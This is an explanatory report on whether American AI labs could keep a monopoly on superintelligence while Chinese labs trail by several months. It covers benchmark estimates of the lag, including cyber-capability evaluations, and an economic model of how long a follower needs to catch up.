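# Whether US labs could keep a monopoly on superintelligence if Chinese labs follow closely behind

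## What a monopoly on superintelligence would mean

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including building better AI. No lab has built it. The companies closest to it are American. A larger group of Chinese companies is about half a year behind, according to most of the experts consulted for the Axios article *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Whether the American companies could become the only ones with superintelligence, and for how long, depends on how quickly the Chinese companies follow, what a leader can do with a short head start, and whether it can hold the others back.

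Two related terms can be confused with superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that roughly matches humans across most intellectual tasks, which is a lower bar. Since autumn 2026, the US government has also used "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind. The federal Super Intelligence Force, described in VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*, therefore covers all AI.

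A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. The leading American labs mostly keep their weights secret and sell access to their models over the internet. Most Chinese labs release open-weight models, meaning that anyone may download the weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission.

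Compute is the computing power available for training, running and researching models. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) includes a lab's chips, data centres and electricity. Serving customers, developing stronger models and making models safer all require the same chips, so a lab that uses more for one has less for the others. Diffusion is the spread of know-how and models from the leader to everyone else by any route, including published papers, staff who change employers, a rival's model outputs and theft. Writers on Chinese policy often use the word differently, to mean the adoption of AI across an economy.

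### Being first, being alone, keeping others out

The word "monopoly" covers three different claims. The first is that a US lab will build superintelligence before anyone else. The second is that US labs will then be the only ones to have it for a while. The third and strongest is that they will be able to prevent others from building it for as long as they choose.

The atomic bomb shows that a country can have a monopoly on a powerful technology without being able to keep it. The United States built the bomb first, but its monopoly lasted just four years, as Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out. Having the only atomic weapons did not give the United States the means to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

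Each claim also needs its own evidence. A lab is first if it has any lead when it reaches superintelligence, even a week. How long it stays alone depends on how good the follower's own research is and how much the follower can learn from the leader. To keep others out, the leader must either cut the follower off from something it needs or improve so fast that the follower falls further behind every month. Economists at RAND have modeled that last possibility. Their model tracks the gaps between two economies in the quality of their technology, how intensively they use it, and their hardware, and is used to find when a temporary lead becomes a lasting constraint on the rival.

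Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Test scores that put American models months ahead make it likelier that an American lab will reach superintelligence first, but they are not evidence that it could stop others from following. It is just as common to make the opposite mistake and assume that a close follower rules out a monopoly. In early 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek matched American models that cost much more, which Fortune (2026) saw as a sign that US companies would not hold a monopoly on advanced language models. But a follower that reproduces today's models within months could still reach superintelligence too late, if a few months alone with it gave the leader a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals.

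The Asia Society paper raises the more basic objection that AI development has no clear finish line. If ability grows continuously, no lab crosses into superintelligence on a particular day, and the leader would have a monopoly only on its most recent months of progress. The follower would reach each level of ability while the leader held the next. The value of such a monopoly depends on how much more a lab can do with one additional level.

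### Three ways to measure a lead

Suppose the best American model scores 100 on a test, the best Chinese model scores 88, and both are gaining two points a month. The capability gap, the current difference in ability, is 12 points. The calendar lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, is six months.

Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped today. Dividing the 12-point gap by two points a month gives six months again, but that holds only if the follower makes all its progress unaided. If instead 0.4 of its two monthly points come from its own research and 1.6 from diffusion, and the diffusion part shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap, the follower slows down as it approaches the leader's level. It still trails by nearly four points after six months and catches up only after about twelve.

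The example shows that being six months behind is different from being six months from catching up, but its scores are invented. The six and twelve months come from the scenario in which Gan separates the three measures. Gan took them as assumptions from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

The lag can also mislead when progress speeds up, because the difference in what the two sides' models can do grows even if the lag stays the same. If both sides gained four points a month, the same six-month lag would mean a gap of 24 points.

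### The labs

The American field is small. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, identifies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies competing at the frontier, and notes that xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia are also building models. A US monopoly would therefore be shared by companies that compete with each other.

Dozens of companies in China build competitive models, and their origins vary. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Tsinghua University spun out Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes Qwen. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the chatbot Doubao and Seedance, a video generator that alarmed Hollywood in 2026. New companies keep entering the field. In June 2026 Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model it had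 trained entirely on Chinese chips, and within weeks it was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

Rankings shift quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but had slipped to ninth by mid-September as American labs released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The number of Chinese labs matters more for a monopoly than any one ranking, because a leader would have to keep all of them out. Gul observes that China would stay in the contest even if one or two of its companies faltered.

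### What the Chinese labs and Beijing are aiming at

If nobody in China wanted superintelligence, the US might gain a monopoly by default. Some well-informed observers think the Chinese government, at least, has little interest in building it. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. He said they want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices.

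The official plans fit that description. The 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), but did not tie that goal to any particular level of machine ability. The newer "AI Plus" programme sets numerical targets for use. Smart devices and AI agents are to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*. Some companies share this outlook. A manager at the Shanghai lab MiniMax said AI would become like water, electricity or coal, according to ECNS's *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026), a state-media report.

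Governments can hide their aims, so Chan's February essay *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) looks at what Beijing does. He argues that a government racing to AGI would import as many advanced American chips as it could, put the country's scattered computing power under central control and stop its companies from giving away their best models. He found that Beijing was instead rationing imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to protect domestic chipmakers, leaving Alibaba and Tencent in control of their own data centres, and promoting open models. Its position on open models has since become less clear. At Shanghai's AI conference in July, lab leaders reported no pressure to close their models, but Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes press reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones.

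The founders of the Chinese labs talk quite differently. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that the company's destination was AGI, and Yang Zhilin says he named Moonshot for the attempt to reach it. In July 2026, minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors leaked. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* interprets them as showing that he intends to put the vast majority of DeepSeek's resources into finding the upper limits of machine intelligence, and that he had considered shutting down its consumer products because DeepSeek put so little effort into them. In the same month, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, turned his company away from short-term commercial work and towards AGI. "Anything short of the summit is failure," he wrote in a memo to staff, quoted in The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*. One of the memo's four priorities, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder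 outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026), is "fully self-training", meaning models that improve themselves.

Some of this is salesmanship. Liang was speaking to investors, and Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reported that Z.ai planned to pay for its AGI work with the proceeds of a stock-market listing. AGI can also be a modest target. Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* summarizes Z.ai's chief executive as saying that AGI is achievable if it isn't defined too grandly, and one common definition requires only average human performance across many tasks. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), the blogger jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, is a clear exception. He calls AGI a starting point and expects AI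 to develop into a superintelligence that surpasses humans and improves itself.

A lab's beliefs about how to reach human-level AI may matter less than what it builds. Qian observes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that many Chinese scientists expect human-level AI to come through robots that learn from the physical world, a slower route than the one American labs have in mind, where AI writes the code for better AI. Yet MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was generating 80 per cent of its new code. Commercial demand for good coding tools can be enough to take a company a long way towards AI that improves AI.

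Beijing's own position on AGI has shifted slightly. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions exploring paths to AGI and treats this as separate from general-purpose large models. The distinction matters because the Chinese term for AGI can also have the weaker meaning "general-purpose AI", which is how Chan had read most earlier official uses. But the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI, and Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". Chan kept to his earlier verdict when he testified a month after the plan.

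Others think this underrates Beijing. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research institute, argues that wide use and AGI are two tracks of one strategy, in which the state builds computing centres and funds research while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are expected to turn breakthroughs into products at scale. Part of its evidence is Wu's talk of superintelligence, but a chief executive's speech is weak evidence of state policy. DeepSeek's funding is evidence against the argument. In the company's first outside funding round, worth more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), Liang put in 20 billion himself and the national AI fund 1 billion, according to a transcript that Sinocism (2026) translated. Helen Toner of Georgetown University takes a middle position in NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*. She says it is wrong to claim that China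 pursues only applications, since some researchers and some parts of the government have long been interested in superintelligence, though mostly the smaller start-ups hold that view.

On balance, the Chinese state does not appear to be in an all-out race, but several of China's best labs are trying to reach at least AGI. The labs are the greater obstacle to an American monopoly, since a single capable follower is enough to end it. A follower does not need to have believed in the goal beforehand. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, told a conference at Tsinghua in early 2026 that Chinese teams can quickly replicate a technical path once someone has shown that it works. If he is right, Chinese labs would learn from an American success which path to take.

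### Why the question became pressing in 2026

VandeHei sums up American thinking as the belief that the first nation to reach true superintelligence "wins everything". The phrase is his, not an official's, but President Trump wrote in September that the United States was leading China and would continue to, and his interior secretary, Doug Burgum, has spoken of an "AI arms race", as ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* records.

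Some of the people building frontier AI want to slow down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible to leave time for safety work. But he says that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down had no clear answer when Qian asked how big it would have to be.

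## How far the Chinese labs are behind

Estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese models two to ten months behind the best American ones, with most between four and eight. The testers disagree mainly because they give the models different tests. A US lab with a two-month lead would have a much shorter monopoly on superintelligence than one with a ten-month lead.

### From a test score to a number of months

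Testers compute a lag by scoring the follower's best model, finding the leader's earliest model that scored at least as well, and counting the months between the two release dates.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, is a good example because so many people tested it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by UK AISI, which tests AI for the British government, compares it with American models on 70 short hacking tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a website. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, so it lagged by four months.

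UK AISI also ran a much longer test called "The Last Ones", in which a model has to take over a simulated company network. The task has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, which puts the lag at almost seven months. The institute treats this result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

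Other testers compared GLM-5.2 with different models. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers mathematics, science and programming as well as hacking, and quotes Z.ai's own view of the model's coding. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb used Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score.

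| Tester | What the test covered | American model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai itself | Coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and Opus 4.8 | Two months or less |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
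| UK AISI | Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |

Anyone who wants a single figure for overall ability has to combine tests of very different difficulty. CAISI does this with item response theory, a method from exam design that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

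pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the task succeeds half the time. CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once.

CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and put its lag at eight months, because it performed most like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so if DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 times in 100.

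### The main estimates

The research group Epoch AI also combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average three months, or seven points, behind the best models of any kind. In May 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) put the average gap since January at four months, or eight points. Scores for single models are quite uncertain. Epoch AI gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3 that includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2.

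Epoch's later results are for narrower skills, and the lags are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September test of how well models understand photos of IKEA furniture during assembly, in which open-weight models were about seven months behind. In October, Epoch found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The four-month lag from May was for general ability, so these figures don't show that the lag had nearly doubled.

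UK AISI has used similar tests over a longer period and found that the lag is shrinking. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 were six to ten months behind at hacking, while GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind.

Another comparison, made after DeepSeek V4 came out, used 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. It divided each benchmark into score levels, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model reaching a level and the first open model reaching it. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several levels in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 reached in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. By mid-2026, open models were four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private ones.

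Mozilla, the non-profit that makes the Firefox browser, estimated that open models are about 4.4 months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla calculated the gap using data from the research group METR, which measures how long tasks take a human expert and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy, but the figure is close to Epoch's for general ability.

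The broad estimates from December are a little higher. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* (1 December) put the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (3 December) put it at six to seven months.

### From third place in July to 18 points behind in November

Kimi K3 briefly made Chinese labs appear to have caught up. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026, and only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index. According to NDTV, within hours it also became the first Chinese model to lead the coding leaderboard of the testing site Arena. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. The chief technology officer of a software-testing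 firm told NDTV that the gap would soon disappear.

The blogger Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put Moonshot's model at least four months behind and guessed six. K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which made it the largest open model so far. Zvi thought that its size explained many of its gains and that Moonshot could not soon repeat such an increase in size. A preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index put K3 exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models, so if the score was right, K3 was about as good as expected for its release date.

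By mid-September K3 had fallen to ninth. On 27 November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. In Mozilla's data, which ended on 1 September, the best open model had been only three points behind the leader.

The two gaps are hard to compare because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between. Chinese models do somewhat worse on some of the added tests, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Tom's Hardware forecast that the lag might grow to nine months. It started from Mozilla's figure of three to six months and assumed that tighter limits on chips and on distillation (training one model on another's outputs) will slow the Chinese labs further.

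Sebastian Raschka, a research engineer who works on language models, avoids the problem of changing tests by using the first version of Artificial Analysis's Progress Index for every model since May 2024. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarizes his results. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro had 337 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 368.

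By that date K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days, since Claude Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level on about 1 September. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model is released, and then it immediately shrinks. Measuring on the day of a Chinese release therefore gives a smaller number than measuring a month later.

Raschka's figures give little evidence that the lag widened between summer and winter. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July, and K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind in early December. The gap in ability could still have grown if progress sped up. Zvi suspected this in July, writing that K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models but that "the months are denser now".

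The measured gap depends heavily on the index used. In the same week, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 28 per cent below Claude Fable 5.2 on one Artificial Analysis index and 8 per cent below it on the other.

### Why the estimates disagree

A lab can prepare for tests when it knows the questions, and DeepSeek V4's results show how much difference this may make. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's tests, it was eight months behind. CAISI had settled on its list before it saw any results, so it could not have chosen tests because DeepSeek did badly on them.

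The gap between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 varies widely by test, so the individual scores are more informative than the average. On a well-known public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 per cent against GPT-5.5's 96. It was much further behind on private tests, scoring 44 per cent against 78 on CAISI's test of rewriting programs in another language and 46 against 79 on abstract reasoning puzzles. Secrecy can't fully explain these larger gaps, because DeepSeek V4 was just as far behind on a set of hacking challenges that CAISI had made public, scoring 32 per cent against 71. Those challenges are hard and require many steps, which may matter as much as whether the questions are secret.

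In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis note that labs can prepare for a public benchmark without seeing its questions, by building large numbers of practice tasks that closely resemble it. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own selection of tests, but the firm's staff kept using Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

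Private tests have their own faults, and some make Chinese models look worse than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may set the models up badly. American labs have also had access to some supposedly private material, including OpenAI's access to part of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, which could have raised its scores. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek V4 on chips it rented itself and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results. UK AISI says its figures probably understate open models' abilities slightly, because it did not tune its setup to maximize their performance.

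The size of the gap also depends on which skills are tested. In July, Kimi K3 was the best model in the world at building web pages but was far behind at breaking into software. The Chinese models have nearly caught up on the contest mathematics problems in CAISI's set, but almost all strong models now do well on those problems, so they are no longer useful for comparing them.

Estimates given as percentages don't show how many months behind the Chinese labs are. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) took its figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, which had found a gap of 9 per cent a month earlier and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave 3 per cent. A week later Epoch published its estimate that the lag in hacking was six to seven months. Both October figures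 can be right. If the follower scores 97 and the leader 100, the gap is 3 per cent, but the leader may have reached 97 last month or last year. The percentage gap also shrinks as a test becomes too easy for both sides, even if the lag in months stays the same.

Several of the estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones. Some open-weight models are American, including Meta's Llama 3.1 and Amazon's Ergo, and some Chinese models are closed, including Alibaba's larger Qwen 4. In practice the difference has been small. Repeating the 17-benchmark comparison with only Chinese open models hardly changed the results for any period after July 2024, and the highest-ranked Chinese model in November, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was also the highest-ranked open-weight model. If Chinese labs stopped publishing their best weights, however,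 the open-weight estimates would no longer be a good guide to China's position.

The choice of release date distorts the lag too, though by less. Raschka uses the day the weights become public. Moonshot was already selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights on 27 July. Using 16 July instead would reduce K3's lag from 95 days to about 84.

People who agree on the size of today's lag can still disagree about whether it is shrinking or growing. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the second era, which began with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview in September 2024, it took eight and a half months. In the third era, when models began to carry out long tasks on a computer, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2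 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era. The 17-benchmark comparison found instead that the lag was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since.

Whether the Chinese labs appear to be catching up depends on when the measurement starts, partly because of a cycle that Cloutier and colleagues describe. An American lab finds a new way to make models better and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and close in. Measured from January 2025, almost any later date looks worse, because DeepSeek released R1 that month and an open model had just come close to OpenAI's newest kind of model. Starting a month earlier gives the opposite impression. On yaroslavvb's chart, the lag peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. The halving is a weak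 basis for a forecast because it rests on only three eras.

Six to seven months seems a reasonable central estimate of the gap in general ability at the end of 2026. The lower estimates rely more on public tests, which labs can train for, while the highest come from a few private tests that may be unfair to Chinese models. Qian points out that evaluations over the past year have consistently found Chinese models behind, despite headlines about them catching up.

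### Models that American labs have not released

All these estimates compare models that outsiders have been able to test, but a monopoly would depend on the best model each lab has, including unreleased ones. A lab can use a new model internally for months before it sells access, and a lab with superintelligence would probably do the same.

The lag between finished models is the public lag plus the time the American lab waits before release, minus the time the Chinese lab waits. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They assume that Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos, a more recent model, in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public. With a public lag of six months, a 114-day delay would make the lag between finished models nearly ten months if the Chinese lab released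 its model immediately, or nearly eight if it waited two months.

These figures are rough because the mid-February date is an assumption and nobody outside the Chinese labs knows how long they hold their models back. Some people argue that Chinese labs only seem to be catching up because American labs now spend longer on safety tests before releasing their models. Cloutier and colleagues reply that the delay for GPT-4 was longer than the one they estimate for Mythos. That answers the argument about the trend, but the present lag is still larger than the public tests show.

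### Has a Chinese model matched Claude Mythos Preview?

The usual method of measuring the lag counts only the capability levels that a Chinese model has already reached, because the full lag for other levels isn't yet known. If American labs make an advance that is unusually hard to copy, the average lag won't reflect that difficulty until a Chinese lab copies it.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. The institute estimates that open models are four to seven months behind, based on matches with earlier models, but it warned that this estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

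GLM-5.2, released in June, was far behind Mythos Preview at hacking. CAISI tested both models on ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 21. On a second set of hacking challenges, the scores were 66 and 39. The two models were almost level in mathematics, so a mathematics test alone would not have shown the gap.

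Kimi K3 did better the following month. In a joint test by the British and American institutes, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts, while the two most capable American models did so in six and seven.

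K3's results on ExploitBench were weaker. The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 achieved it on none. UK AISI and CAISI caution that K3's overall hacking score depends on this one benchmark. They also ran the American models without the safeguards that ordinary customers face, so the comparison reflects what the models can do rather than what the public can get them to do.

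In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3 and advertised its "emergent cyber capabilities". Z.ai had kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and got all the improvement from further training, as noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind at hacking. Whether that means it had reached the level of Mythos Preview depends on the date the lag is counted from. Counting back from the model's release gives January or February, well before Mythos Preview appeared, while counting back from Epoch's publication in October gives March or April, around the time it appeared.

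Even if GLM-5.3 is half a year behind US models, it is good enough to do serious harm. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, the fix is often public before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into attacks for six Firefox releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 to produce and needed only one click from the victim.

On 1 December, 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese model to match Mythos within months. At least seven months had passed since Mythos appeared, and seven months was the longest lag that UK AISI had found for GLM-5.2. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after the joint test and Epoch's hacking comparison. Neither covered that model, so it may already match Mythos on some hacking tests.

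## How long a follower needs to catch up

If American labs stopped improving their models today, Chinese labs six months behind would probably need seven to twelve months to catch up. The catch-up time depends on how much of the Chinese labs' progress is their own work and how much they take from American labs, which nobody has measured. This time matters for a monopoly because it limits how long a lab that had just built superintelligence could stop to make sure it was safe.

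### Gan's model of a leader and a follower

In the model that Gan uses, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, every month, and diffusion adds a share, δ, of the capability gap G. The follower's monthly progress is therefore

a + δG.

Economists use a similar rule for technology that spreads between countries. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) models a country that imports its AI and keeps closing a share of the gap between its technology and the world's best. That share, δ, depends on factors such as how open the country is to trade and how well its industries and workers can absorb the imported technology. Governments can influence these factors, so δ can change.

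Suppose the leader stops when the gap is G₀. From then on, the gap shrinks at a rate of a + δG a month. The sum G + a/δ then shrinks at the constant rate δ, like a decaying radioactive sample, so after t months

G + a/δ = (G₀ + a/δ) e^(−δt).

The follower draws level when G reaches zero. Setting G to zero and solving for the time gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a.

The number u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If u is 4, the follower is gaining four times as much from diffusion as from its own research.

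Gan also assumes that the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt. Its speed was then a + δG₀, so its calendar lag, which Gan calls the raw lead, was G₀ / (a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

T / lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

Without diffusion, u is zero and the ratio is 1. The ratio rises with u and has no upper limit. A follower that did no research of its own would never quite catch up, because each month it would close only a fraction of the remaining gap.

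### Six months behind, twelve months to catch up

Gan's main case, with a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time, has a ratio of 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. If the starting gap counts as 1, δ is about 0.133 and a is about 0.034. The follower starts out closing a sixth of the gap each month, and diffusion supplies about 80 per cent of that. The formula gives this course:

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap left | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion |
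|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.034 | 0.133 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.034 | 0.078 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.034 | 0.041 |
| 9 | 0.12 | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.034 | 0 |

The follower could keep up with an advancing leader only because the leader kept producing new things to copy. Once the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy, and by the end it is progressing at a fifth of its original speed.

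The share of the follower's progress that must come from diffusion depends heavily on the lag. If the catch-up time is still twelve months, that share is 94 per cent with a lag of four months and 58 per cent with a lag of eight months. With a lag of six and a half months, in the middle of the best current estimates, it is about 75 per cent.

### A leader that slows down or speeds up

A leader might slow down instead of stopping. If it advances by v a month, the gap changes by v − a − δG a month and settles at

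(v − a) / δ.

If v is at least as large as a, the follower never overtakes the leader. If v is smaller, the follower eventually does, unless the leader reaches its goal first. Diffusion doesn't affect which of these happens, because a follower that has caught up has nothing left to copy and can get ahead only through its own research.

In the main case, the leader could slow to just above a fifth of its original speed and stay ahead, but the follower would then need less time to catch up if the leader stopped. If the leader slowed to half speed, the gap would shrink towards 0.37 and the catch-up time would fall from twelve months to just under seven. A lab that planned to slow down first and stop later could not count on the full twelve months.

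Under the formula, the leader can also gain only a limited amount of time by speeding up. If the leader doubled its speed, the gap would more than double, to about 2.3, but the calendar lag would grow only from 6 months to 6.8. However fast the leader moved, the lag would stay below 1/δ, or about seven and a half months. US labs could not have a monopoly on a given level of ability for longer than that as long as diffusion closes 13 per cent of the gap each month. A longer monopoly would require less diffusion, or a follower that could absorb only a smaller share of the gap as it widened.

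### Slowing the follower down

The leader's government can lengthen the catch-up time by hindering the follower's research or reducing diffusion. If the follower is six months behind and would otherwise take twelve months to catch up, a 10 per cent cut in either its research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months.

Gan also simulated larger changes in a fuller version of the model, in which compute grows and better AI speeds up research. Halving the diffusion rate, which represents better protection of secrets, raised the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Two other changes represent restrictions on chips. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raised the catch-up time to 13.3 months, and cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raised it to 13.5.

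The cuts differ in size and kind, so these figures favour protecting secrets over restricting chips less than they seem to. Halving the growth of research capacity leaves the follower's current research speed unchanged and only slows its later increase. In the simple formula, halving the follower's own research speed raises the catch-up time to a little over 16 months, almost exactly as much as halving diffusion does.

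None of these changes adds even half a year. In this model, a government that wanted a lead of several years would have to cut the follower's research or diffusion far more deeply, or cut both.

### Where the twelve months come from

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) puts the American lead at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about twelve months to catch up if the US halted. Its reason is that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. The twelve-month figure is a judgment, and the paper does not show a calculation for it.

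The forecasters chose a long catch-up time because they believed that diffusion was large, and Gan derived the 80 per cent share from that time. The share is therefore not independent evidence that diffusion is important. Gan describes it as implied by the model, not directly measured.

Measuring the lag can't establish how much of a follower's catching up comes from research and how much from diffusion. A follower that stays six months behind must be closing a sixth of the gap each month, but this determines only the sum of a and δG₀. That sum could be nearly all research or nearly all diffusion, and test scores would look the same in either case as long as both the leader and the follower kept improving.

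One forecast offers only an uncertain check on the twelve months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) extended the trend of Chinese scores on Epoch's index to forecast when it would reach Claude Mythos Preview's level. The trend gets there in March 2027, eleven months after that model appeared. Separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai get there in late December 2026, after a little under nine months. However, the same index put Kimi K3 only 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

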